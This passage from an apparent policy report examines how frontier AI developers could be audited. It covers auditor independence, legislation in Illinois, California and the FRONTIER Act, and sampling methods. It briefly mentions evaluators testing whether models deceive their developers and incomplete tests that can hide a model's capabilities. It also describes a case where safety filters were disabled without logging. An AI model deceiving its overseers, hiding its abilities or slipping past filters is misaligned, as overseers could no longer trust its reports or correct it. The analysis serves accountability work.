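The firms also left large gaps in opinions that were supposed to give reasonable assurance. EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, including the main duties on systemic risk, because the Commission was investigating and might find contrary evidence. KPMG skipped six provisions for TikTok. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that permits these omissions, and notes that the auditors reported full cooperation from the platforms. FTI examined and criticised X's risk assessments despite an open investigation.

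In its audit of YouTube, EY also declined to give "any form of assurance" on the design, operation and monitoring of the algorithms because, it said, algorithms may not work consistently as intended. That seems a stronger reason to test them than to exclude them. An AI safety opinion with the same disclaimer about the model would be nearly useless, since the model is the source of the risk.

*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (DSA Observatory, 2025) describes how X replaced FTI with BDO for the second round. BDO reached no negative conclusions on individual duties but issued a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million over its advertising transparency and verification badges, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*.

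There is little sign so far that the audits have improved how platforms assess risk. *The Digital Services Act*, an analysis by EPD, a network of pro-democracy organisations, found "no meaningful evolution" between the first two sets of risk reports in how platforms dealt with threats to elections. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* criticised Meta's assessment of scam advertisements, a risk it said had remained largely unchanged over four annual reports. Meta can still contest the finding. Facebook's first audit could not have warned of the problem, because EY reached no conclusion on the duties involved.

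The 2026 round offers some evidence that official guidance helps. The Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and Scott and Jahangir report that most companies now compare their practices with them. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its users, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors, as it had the year before. The guidelines were therefore probably not decisive, but they make such a finding easier to defend.

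These audits will soon apply to a frontier AI developer. In August 2026, the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026) puts the compliance deadline at the end of December. Under the Commission's rules, the first audit period starts then, and the auditor has a year to finish. OpenAI should therefore have a report by about the end of 2027, just before the Illinois duty begins. The DSA audit will cover matters such as illegal content and children's safety, so a good result would not show that OpenAI followed its Preparedness Framework.

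### Phasing in AI safety audits

The CSRD suggests that a law that starts with light audits should set a date at the outset for an automatic move to stronger ones. SB 253 usefully varies the level of assurance by subject. An AI auditor could give reasonable assurance in the first year on facts that leave clear records, such as whether a required test took place before release and whether the right executive approved it. Conclusions on how well a misuse filter works could start at a lower level and rise once auditors agree on how to test one. The audit report would need to state which level applied to each commitment, or readers might assume that the strongest level covered everything.

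The cost argument that ended the EU's planned rise in assurance is weaker for AI. Thousands of companies faced the cost of sustainability assurance, many with modest effects on the environment. Illinois covers only a handful of large developers, and a $1 million audit would cost any of them less than 0.2% of annual sales. Starting with a low level of assurance is also more dangerous for AI. A company that understates its emissions can correct the figure the next year with little harm done in the meantime, but a correction would not help people already hurt because an auditor missed a broken safeguard.

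The DSA suggests that a demanding level of assurance means little if auditors can choose what to leave out. A legislator could require AI auditors to publish how they interpret each commitment and to examine matters even when they are under investigation. Otherwise, an auditor following EY's reasoning could refuse to reach a conclusion on the OpenAI safeguards at issue in California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, which are among the safeguards readers most want checked. With these requirements, the auditor would still need to consider the evidence in the case and might reasonably qualify its opinion.

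DSA auditors also apply the same legal text to every platform, and the Commission and the courts can gradually settle what it means. An auditor of an AI developer who doubts the developer's reading of its own framework has no comparable authority to consult. The Commission can also conduct its own investigation when an audit is poor, and it can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The Illinois attorney general can seek only much smaller penalties and would usually have to start from a redacted report.

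## Choosing an auditor: competence, independence and pay

Few organisations are ready to audit a frontier developer. Some understand the models and others know how to audit a company, but hardly any are good at both. Many also depend on developers for income, joint research or access to models.

### Who could do the work

Auditing a developer's promises about hacking tests, misuse filters and the security of model weights takes several kinds of expertise. A specialist in model evaluation has to judge whether the tests brought out the model's full ability, because a careless test can make a dangerous model look harmless. A security specialist has to determine who could copy the weights. Someone who knows corporate governance has to read the release approval and find out whether the executive who signed it could realistically have refused.

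The audit also needs someone trained in auditing, who decides how many records to sample, which evidence to trust and whether the failures add up to a material deviation. A skilled hacker who breaks a filter three times in March has found three flaws, but can't draw a conclusion about the whole year from them.

| Candidate | Strengths | Gaps | Possible conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | Audit method, large staffs, existing rules on independence | Little experience of testing models for dangerous abilities | Some sell or use the developers' products |
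| Security assessors, such as Schellman | Access controls, protection of weights, certification | Judging biological or loss-of-control risks | Repeat certification work for developers |
| Specialist evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research | Drawing out hidden abilities, testing for deception | Small staffs, little practice in company-wide audits | Reliance on developers for access, joint research |
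| Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute | Technical staff, access to secret knowledge about weapons | No practice of signing opinions on companies | Governments buy AI and want their own industry to succeed |

The accounting firms have already done similar audits under the Digital Services Act. EY refused to give any assurance on YouTube's algorithms, which suggests that a firm might do the same for an AI model it does not understand. The firms also have commercial ties to developers. In 2024 PwC became the first reseller of OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, and in 2025 Deloitte agreed to give Anthropic's Claude to its staff of more than 470,000.

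The evaluators have different conflicts of interest. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, worked with OpenAI in 2025 on a training method to reduce such behaviour. If it audited OpenAI's safeguards against deception, it would be judging a method it had helped develop.

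Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia when no single organisation has enough expertise. For example, an accounting firm could sign the report and hire an evaluator to test the models. The firm would still have to know enough to challenge the evaluator's work, or its signature would add little.

Some of these combinations already exist on a smaller scale. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI agents and certifies them against its own standard, recently announced a joint service. It pairs SOC 2, an accountant's examination of a company's security controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. The service is for companies that sell or use agents and would not show whether a frontier developer followed its framework.

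None of the six companies in the White House accord appears to have publicly named its auditor by early December 2026. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. She runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the omissions are plain in the accord itself.

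### What Illinois requires of the auditor

The Illinois General Assembly requires an auditor with "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results.

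The developer decides whether a firm is competent, since no agency has to approve the choice. A firm that once hired a safety researcher for a single project could argue that it qualifies. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", American accountants' term for their rules on auditing accounts. Frontier safety has no equivalent, so a firm that isn't run by accountants would have to choose a standard such as ISAE 3000 and defend the choice.

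The Act does not define "financial interest". It clearly rules out an auditor that owns shares in the developer, but whether it rules out one that earns commission from selling the developer's software is much less clear. The SEC prohibits most direct business relationships between a public company and its financial auditor, but Illinois has no such rule for AI audits.

An auditor that complies with the Act's ban on tying pay to results can still lose money by writing a critical report, because the client may not rehire it. Suppose an auditor charges $1 million a year and hopes to keep the client for four more years. If a critical report raises the chance of losing the client from 10% to 60%, the report costs the auditor $2 million in expected fees, twice its annual fee.

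The Sarbanes-Oxley Act prohibits financial auditors from selling their audit clients certain services, such as bookkeeping and the design of financial systems. The partner who leads an audit must step aside after five years. If a member of the audit team becomes the client's chief financial officer, the firm generally cannot audit that client for a year. A public company that changes its auditor must disclose the change and any recent disagreements with the former auditor.

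The Illinois audit rules contain none of these limits. An auditor could sell the developer consulting worth ten times the audit fee, help design the safeguards it later tests, and stay for 20 years. Doing other work for a client is a well-known conflict of interest for auditors. In Brazil, prosecutors accused the firm that certified the stability of the Brumadinho dam of protecting its other business with the dam's owner. A developer could also replace a critical auditor every year without explaining why. In Europe, X replaced its auditor FTI with BDO after FTI criticised its risk assessments.

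The auditor's report must list the people who worked on it, describe how the firm manages conflicts of interest, and disclose any conflicts those people have. But the Act does not explicitly require the firm to disclose its own conflicts, so the report might omit a large consulting contract with the developer.

### Federal licences for verification organisations

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, copies the Illinois rules on competence, financial interests and pay almost word for word for its compliance auditors. Its rules for the independent verification organizations (IVOs) that would assess the largest developers are much stricter.

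An applicant for an IVO licence would submit a plan to the under secretary of commerce for AI security. The plan would set out the applicant's tests and metrics, how it would prescribe fixes and check that the developer made them, how it would keep its methods up to date as the technology changes, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. To grant the licence, the under secretary would have to find every element of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. Expert panels on particular risks could advise on the decision.

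Independence from a whole industry is a strict requirement. It might exclude an accounting firm that resells any developer's models, even if that developer is not a client. Read literally, it would also exclude any IVO once a developer paid it, so much would depend on how the regulations define independence.

The under secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if, among other reasons, its plan was misleading, it lost its independence or technology made its methods obsolete. The most unusual reason is that a model the IVO verified fails to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The IVO could then keep its licence only by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes, and that the model failed because the developer did not carry them out.

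An independent verification organisation (IVO) might report that a model's filter lets through too many requests for help with biological weapons, and recommend a second filter. If the developer ignored the advice, the IVO would keep its licence. If the developer installed the second filter and the model still fell short, the IVO would lose its licence because its remedy was inadequate, even though it had reported the problem. An IVO that never mentioned the filter would also lose its licence.

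This gives an IVO a strong reason to look for problems, which most auditors who depend on their clients lack. It may also lead the IVO to list many weaknesses and recommend expensive fixes mainly to protect itself. The under secretary would also have to prove that a model's risk was unacceptable, which is hard before anything has gone wrong.

Revocation may also be hard to use in a small market. If only two IVOs held licences, revoking one could leave several developers without an assessor. Perhaps for this reason, the bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs. The duty to hire an IVO would start only a year after the first one with room for clients received its licence, so if no organisation qualified, the largest developers would never have to undergo an adequacy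 assessment.

The threat of losing a licence matters more because the bill protects IVOs from lawsuits. After a catastrophe, victims could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. If a model caused $5 billion of damage in a cyberattack that injured nobody, the victims would have no claim against the IVO, even if the IVO had lied.

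There is a decent argument for giving auditors some legal protection, because no audit firm could pay for a mass-casualty disaster and few would accept a $1 million contract that might bankrupt them. Brundage and colleagues also favour protecting auditors who act in good faith, but only if they follow best practices and the protection doesn't leave a gap in liability. The bill's protection seems too broad by that standard, because dishonest auditors lose it only when someone is killed or seriously injured.

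### California's registry of auditors

California has started to regulate auditors before requiring any frontier developer to hire one. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported that Governor Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors, and SB 813 creates a system for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). The FRONTIER Act bill uses the same name, but California's IVOs would get their status from the state.

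*AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), as enacted, prohibits anyone who has not registered from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029. A covered audit is one that examines the controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so an audit of whether they do would very probably count, even if the developer commissioned it voluntarily. AB 1405 may not affect the first Illinois audits, which start a year earlier, because it protects audits required under statutes that take effect before it does.

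To register, an auditor gives the state a list of its certifications, a description of up to 500 words, and an account of its procedures and the standards it applies. Registration does not test the auditor's skill, and the state must publish a notice that it does not endorse anyone on the registry.

The rules of conduct are more useful and cover several matters that Illinois leaves out. An auditor may not evaluate a control that it designed, built or operated for the client. Nobody may seek a job with the client while working on its audit. The firm may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit while working for the client in the previous 12 months. Employees can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry after giving notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem.

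Licensed accountants and their firms satisfy the independence rules by following their profession's standards, including the AICPA's code of conduct. If the state decides that an accountant or firm has broken the law, the California Board of Accountancy investigates. This avoids duplicate rules, but specialist evaluators and accounting firms that do the same kind of audit will answer to different bodies.

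An earlier version of the bill, analysed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), barred auditors from accepting a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars job talks only during the audit, so auditors can apply to a client as soon as the audit ends. A longer ban would have made it harder to recruit from a very small pool of experts, many of whom move between developers and evaluators. Brundage and colleagues still recommend waiting periods for moves in both directions between auditors and developers.

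SB 813 first proposed that the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have had a legal presumption in their favour if sued for personal injury or property damage. A later version created a state commission to write safety standards. The final law, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), drops both the presumption and the commission. It gives the Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to take steps towards selecting and regulating independent verification organisations, and requires it to consult working groups on standards. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary. Without the legal presumption, developers have less reason to use it.

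OpenAI supported both California bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because they would create state-specific rules while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Industry groups had earlier called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent", with no settled procedures or professional rules. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) concluded that the lack of such an ecosystem was the main obstacle to requiring audits in California, where several bills had lost their audit clauses.

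California has rules for auditors but does not require frontier developers to hire them. Illinois requires audits but has few rules for the auditors, and it could borrow California's rules on self-review and job moves without setting up a registry.

| | Illinois auditor | FRONTIER Act compliance auditor | FRONTIER Act IVO | California registered auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official approval | None | None | Federal licence | Registration from 2029 |
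| Competence | Demonstrated, judged by the developer | Demonstrated, judged by the developer | Staff and methods approved by the under secretary | Required, but with no test before registration |
| Financial ties | No financial interest either way, no pay tied to results | Same as Illinois | Independence from the AI industry | No interest that would reasonably impair independence |
| Auditing its own work | No specific rule | No specific rule | Left to regulations | Prohibited |
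| Job moves | No specific rule | No specific rule | Left to regulations | No job talks during the audit, 12-month wait for some former staff |
| Main sanction | Loss of the client | Loss of the client | Loss of the licence | Removal from the registry |

### Accreditation and an auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose going beyond a registry to an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for particular specialities. A firm endorsed only for security, for example, might have to bring in a partner to assess biological risk.

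One proposal is to create a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB. It would write standards, subject to final government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. In the meantime, under the same proposal, AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers would pay for public assessments of audit quality.

An overseer could review every audit report, since a handful of frontier developers would produce only a handful a year, whereas the PCAOB can inspect only a small share of thousands of audits. But the overseer would be vulnerable to the political pressure that now raises doubts about the PCAOB's inspection results. Funding from companies and donors would also cause problems, because the developers would probably be the largest contributors.

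Too few frontier audits exist to base accreditation on a record of good ones, so early criteria would partly be guesses. In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended that the government work towards certifying AI auditors. It also recommended that, where there were no agreed standards, auditors show their work so that others could evaluate them. An accreditation body could start by requiring applicants to publish their methods and let another team repeat some of their tests.

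### What happened when clients stopped choosing

The best evidence on client-paid audits comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required its most polluting plants to choose and pay private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the environmental regulator.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They describe the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new system, and the rest continued to choose and pay their auditors.

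The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the 233 plants and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements, a procedure called back-checking. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, which suggests they were inventing numbers and not just making mistakes.

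The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one. Their skills and equipment were the same, so this is strong evidence that their incentives were the main problem. Gujarat adopted random assignment for its environmental audits in 2015.

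The plants got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment cannot show which change mattered most. The same reforms may also achieve less in AI audits. Inspectors can measure dust again and compare the result with a legal limit, but a second AI auditor who disagrees about whether a safeguard is "robust" might have a different opinion. Back-checks would work better for numerical promises backed by records, such as a maximum rate of successful attacks on a filter, because another team could recalculate the rate from the raw data.

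### Other ways to pay AI auditors

Developers could pay into a common fund that pays the auditors. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic has proposed this for outside evaluators in a policy framework, along with government funding and a possible licensing system. Illinois could collect the money fairly easily, because it will already charge large developers for the cost of running its disclosure scheme.

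Paying auditors from a pooled fund would change little if each developer still chose its own auditor, because a firm that wants to be chosen again would have the same reason to be lenient. The fund would also need a rule for choosing auditors.

A regulator could choose the auditor at random from a list of qualified firms, as in Gujarat. The developer would reasonably worry about an auditor that also works for a rival or cannot keep secrets, so the regulator could let it reject one or two firms if it gives its reasons in writing. The regulator could also appoint each auditor for a single term of, say, three years. The auditor would then have time to learn how the company works and no reason to soften its findings to win renewal.

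Assigning auditors works only if there are enough firms to choose from. If only three firms can test for biological risk and two of them do other work for the developer, only one independent firm is left to draw. The regulator also has to know who is qualified, and an emergency management agency like the one in Illinois may not. A list of accredited auditors would help a lot with this.

Insurers could hire the auditors instead. An insurer that would have to pay after a disaster wants to know whether the safeguards work, and it can charge a careless developer more. This incentive weakens when the possible harm is much larger than the policy. If a policy pays at most $100 million, the insurer has the same financial stake in a $100 million accident as in a $10 billion one. Insurers may also exclude AI risks entirely. Brundage and colleagues ask governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests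 for such exclusions, and to require frontier companies that sell to the state to carry explicit cover for AI risks. Insurers also compete for customers, so one that demanded a tough audit might lose business to one that did not.

For the first audits, the developer will almost certainly choose and pay the auditor, because neither the Illinois Act nor the White House accord provides for another arrangement. A developer that wanted outsiders to trust the result could give up some of its control. Its independent directors could hire the auditor for a fixed, non-renewable term, disclose the fee and any other work the firm does for the company, and pay a second firm to repeat a random sample of the tests. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, the second firm might add a few hundred thousand dollars to the cost, which any company large enough to fall under the Illinois Act could easily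 afford.

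## Gathering evidence: access, tests of controls and sampling

An independent auditor can still issue the wrong opinion if the developer chooses what the auditor reads. A compliance audit therefore uses the same steps as an audit of internal controls. The auditor plans the work, follows one case through the company, checks whether each important control could work and whether it did work all year, and investigates any failures. A 2025 paper by Homewood and colleagues on third-party compliance reviews adapts this approach to frontier AI and sets out options for who conducts the review, what they read and how deeply they test.

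### Planning the work

The paper compares six kinds of reviewer: accounting firms, model evaluators, security firms, management consultants, law firms and small firms that audit AI products. Lawyers are good at interviews and internal investigations, and legal privilege can keep their findings confidential, which benefits the company more than the public. The paper suggests using a Big Four accounting firm alone for a minimal review, adding an evaluation firm for a more ambitious one, and bringing in several kinds of specialist for the most thorough.

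They sort the evidence into four tiers, from the easiest to share to the most sensitive.

| Tier | Examples | What an auditor can learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, signed statements by management | Who is supposed to be responsible | Reveals little about what staff do |
| Procedural | Process documents, approval emails, request tickets | Whether a control exists and left a trail in a particular case | Misses unwritten habits |
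| Operational | Staff interviews, meetings, message threads, walkthroughs | How people do the work from day to day | Takes up a lot of staff time and exposes security details |
| Technical | Test results, system logs, monitoring tools, the auditor's own tests | Whether a safeguard ran and what it did | Needs rare expertise and exposes the most valuable secrets |

A minimal review uses only structural sources, and a moderate one adds procedural sources and staff interviews. Neither would be enough for a firm opinion on whether a developer kept its most important promises, because the evidence for controls such as misuse filters is in system logs. For those promises, the auditor needs all four tiers of evidence.

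The auditor then decides where to spend the most effort. The Illinois audit covers the whole framework, so the auditor can't drop a testable commitment, but can test some much more heavily than others. A rule that two people must approve any copying of model weights deserves extensive testing, because one breach could be irreversible. A promise of annual staff training might need only a look at the attendance records. Homewood and colleagues suggest testing a random set of controls for each objective, which stops the company from predicting the choice. But a random draw could leave out the most important control, so it would be safer to test the critical controls every year and draw at random from the rest.

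Companies can save time by appointing a liaison for the auditor and by reviewing their own compliance first. But a liaison can decide who gets interviewed, so the auditor needs the right to approach staff directly. An internal review also lets the company repair a control before the auditor arrives, so the auditor should ask for the internal report and the date of every repair.

### What an Illinois auditor may see

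The Illinois General Assembly requires a large developer to give its auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read the material on its premises and keep it confidential. It may also restrict note-taking and the copying, keeping or removal of documents. These limits must serve to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

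The security worry is reasonable. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest document rooms, escorts and a record of every file the reviewer opens. A compliance auditor also doesn't need some of the most dangerous material. For example, the auditor can use the access log to find out who copied the model weights, without seeing the weights themselves.

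Brundage and colleagues suggest that when information is too sensitive to hand over, the developer could show it to a few members of the audit team on site or have an AI system summarise it. If the developer's own model writes the summary, the auditor should probably give it no more weight than a statement by management.

The Act leaves three practical problems for the contract to address. It does not specify who decides what is reasonably necessary. It grants access to "materials", which most naturally means documents and data, so an auditor who wants to interview engineers, sit in on meetings or query a model should get those rights in writing. The limits on copying also make it hard to keep a record of the audit. Under ISAE 3000, practitioners should document their work well enough for an experienced outsider to understand it, which an auditor cannot do without taking notes away. The developer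 must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, but the Act has no such rule for the auditor's notes.

One solution would be to store the auditor's working papers on the developer's premises, in a system that the developer cannot edit. The auditor would take away only an index with a digital fingerprint of each document, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if anyone alters the file. A later inspector could then use the fingerprints to confirm that the stored documents were the ones the auditor had read.

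### Following one release from training to deployment

Suppose a developer released eight models in 2028. In its framework, it promised to test each one for hacking ability before release, to have a named executive approve the release, and to put a misuse filter on any model above a threshold. The auditor picks one release and follows it through the company.

1. *Training.* Computing records give the dates of the training run and the model file that came out of it. The auditor records the file's fingerprint.
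2. *Testing.* The auditor compares that fingerprint with the file the evaluators tested and the file customers received. If engineers trained the model further after the tests, the results may describe a different model from the one on sale.
3. *Threshold decision.* The auditor reads all the results, including abandoned test runs, and finds out who compared them with the threshold.
4. *Approval.* The auditor puts the test results, the executive's approval and the release in order of time. An executive who approved the release at 9 a.m. could not have considered results that arrived at 3 p.m.
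5. *Deployment.* The auditor lists every route by which anyone can reach the model, such as the public app, business customers' software, staff tools and contractors' platforms, and checks that the filter covered each one.
6. *Publication.* The auditor compares the transparency report with the results from the second and third steps.

An auditor can use a walkthrough like this to learn where the records come from and where a failure could go unnoticed, but it cannot show that the controls worked all year.

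A failure at Anthropic shows why the list of routes matters. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic later acknowledged that its February 2026 risk report had not considered these platforms. An auditor who took the list of routes from that report would have missed them. An auditor who started from a list of all account holders, or from payments to contractors, would have been more likely to find them.

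### Testing the design of a control

A release check that only confirms a test report exists has a design flaw, because it would accept a blank one. The auditor can test for this in a copy of the release system by asking an engineer to release a dummy model with an empty report. If the release goes through, the control has failed, and there is little point in checking whether staff used it all year.

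The auditor also looks for ways to bypass the control. At Anthropic, a setting meant only for internal use turned off both the filters and the logging, so staff could later find the unfiltered traffic only by going back to the raw transcripts. A control is badly designed if one setting can both disable it and hide that it was disabled, even in a year when nobody uses that setting.

A set of controls can also fail to meet its objective even if each control is sound. Homewood and colleagues give a mock example for the objective that a model's safety case stays accurate after deployment. Their five controls are two staff members assigned to monitor the safety case, a procedure for escalating incidents, a system for sorting user feedback, a quarterly review of threats, and a meeting about the safety case after each release. A company could do all five and still have an outdated safety case, because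 none of the controls requires anyone to update it. An auditor should report that gap before testing whether the meetings took place. Updating the safety case would not necessarily make the model safer.

### Testing whether it operated all year

How much an auditor tests depends on how often a control runs. In the mock example, the quarterly review happens four times a year and the meeting happens eight times for eight releases, but staff might have to sort 900 pieces of user feedback.

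The auditor can test a sample of the 900 items. Suppose staff must sort each item within two days but miss that deadline 5% of the time. The chance that 59 randomly chosen items were all sorted on time is then 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. So if the auditor checks 59 items and finds no exceptions, either the true deviation rate is below 5% or a result with less than a 1-in-20 chance has occurred. Auditors describe this as 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. A sample of 59 is the smallest that gives this confidence, because with 58 items the chance would be 5.1%.

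| Items tested | Exceptions found | Confidence | The deviation rate is probably below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 90% | 8.8% |
| 25 | 0 | 95% | 11.3% |
| 59 | 0 | 95% | 5% |
| 59 | 1 | 95% | 7.8% |
| 93 | 1 | 95% | 5% |

The calculation works only if the auditor draws the items at random. An auditor may have good reasons to look at the busiest week or the days around a release, but can't use those items to estimate a percentage for the whole year.

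Sampling works only if the list of items is complete. Even a perfect random sample from Anthropic's filter logs could not have included any of the 133 million unfiltered exchanges, because the logs did not contain them. Before sampling, the auditor should compare the log with a count from a different system. If the servers answered 500 million requests and the filter recorded 400 million, the company has to explain the other 100 million before the auditor tests the rest.

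Even a sound sample will probably miss rare disasters. A deviation rate of 5% would still allow 45 late items among the 900, and that rate may be tolerable for user feedback but not for unapproved copies of model weights. In 2026, Anthropic went through 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents, according to a letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat. A random sample of 59 runs would have had about a 1 in 800 chance of including any of the three. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have had to check about 89,000 runs. To find failures like these, auditors need software to search every record and people to read what it flags. They would also want answers to the letter's questions about which period, models and kinds of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could affirm that there were no other incidents.

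The meeting after each release was due only eight times, so the auditor must check all eight. If staff skipped one and the auditor checked only five at random, the auditor would have a 37.5% chance of overlooking the skipped meeting. Even one skipped meeting is a finding, because the control failed for one release in eight. Its seriousness depends on what the model could do and whether anything else covered the gap.

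An automatic filter works the same way every time until somebody changes it, so the auditor can send test requests through each route on a few dates and then examine every change to the settings in between. If the log of changes is reliable, this gives better evidence than a sample of ordinary requests, nearly all of which are harmless.

For a few important evaluations, the auditor should also repeat the test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading developers, includes replication among its "confirmatory" assessments, which examine how the developer ran its tests and whether the results support its conclusions. Repeated tests rarely match exactly, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If the developer reported that a model solved 62 of 200 hacking tasks and the auditor's run gives 70, chance could explain the difference. If the auditor's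 run gives 100, probably either the two tests used different models or one was run badly.

### Following up exceptions

An exception is an item that was not handled as promised. The auditor first confirms it with the company, because the record may be missing for an innocent reason. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusion. If the exception is real, the auditor looks for its cause and for other cases with the same cause.

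Suppose one of the 59 sampled items was ten days late. If the person responsible was ill and had no deputy, the auditor should check every item from the days of the absence. Adding more random items is a weaker response. An auditor who finds one exception, then tests 34 more items and finds them clean, has reached the 93 in the table but cannot claim 95% confidence. A control that fails 5% of the time has about a 7.5% chance of passing this procedure, because the extra sample gives it a second chance to pass.

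Anthropic's investigation of its missing filters is a fairly good example of large-scale follow-up. Staff used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, to screen everything people had typed during the affected period, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attack exercises. Staff read all 62, plus a random sample of 30 exercise transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

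An outside auditor would have sought more evidence. The 30 transcripts came from a group of 378, so even if none of the 30 were troubling, up to about 34 in the group could be, at 95% confidence. The auditor would also want to read a random sample of the exchanges Sonnet 5 did not flag, to learn how much it missed. Anthropic concluded that the discovery made other, similar problems more likely, which is a strong reason to test other controls more extensively.

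Exceptions also differ in how they affect the evidence. In October 2024, after the first year of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance, and it still publishes the results (Anthropic, 2026). It found that it had finished some evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It had left some basic techniques out of certain tests, such as asking the model to reason step by step, and one set of tests could not establish the safety margin that the policy required. It had also replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy without updating the policy.

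Anthropic judged that all of these shortfalls posed minimal risk. An auditor would probably agree about the late evaluations, although the report should mention that Anthropic responded by extending the interval to six months. The missing techniques matter more because leaving them out can hide a model's capabilities, so the auditor would need to see the tests repeated properly before accepting the original result.

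### Records made for the audit

Developers will know that an audit is coming and could fabricate evidence for it. If staff skipped a threat review in March, somebody could write the minutes in December and date them March. Making several unconnected systems match the false minutes is much harder than writing them, so the auditor can check the document's version history, the participants' calendars and messages from that week. A large evaluation also uses a lot of computing power, so it should appear in the usage records for the days when it supposedly ran. The best records for these checks come from systems that the audited team cannot edit.

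Interviews can also expose a false record if the auditor separately asks the people named in the minutes what they discussed. Homewood and colleagues report that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not raised with senior management. The paper also gives many reasons employees stay silent, including fear of retaliation, confidentiality agreements, loyalty to colleagues and pay that depends on the company's success. At a developer whose staff own shares, revealing a problem that delays a release could cost an employee a great deal of money. Private interviews and anonymous surveys help a little, as do casual conversations and ordinary meetings, which are harder to rehearse. However, staff who expect an auditor to read their messages may move sensitive discussions elsewhere.

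People also behave better when they expect a visit, which Homewood and colleagues call "review-time behavior". To reduce this problem, the auditor can arrive unannounced, pick an approval from that morning and ask to see the evidence behind it. The Illinois Act does not provide for unannounced visits, so the contract would also have to include this right. Alternatively, the auditor can review the company around each release, so that any extra care staff take because the auditor is there comes when it matters most.

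Some failures come to light only because somebody reports them. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had obtained an access key and were using models, including one of its most capable, outside their assigned work. From 2027, Illinois will require large developers to have an internal channel for anonymous safety reports, to send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and to share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. The auditor can read the reports, choose some and check whether anyone investigated them. A year with no reports at a company of several thousand people might mean that staff do not trust the channel.

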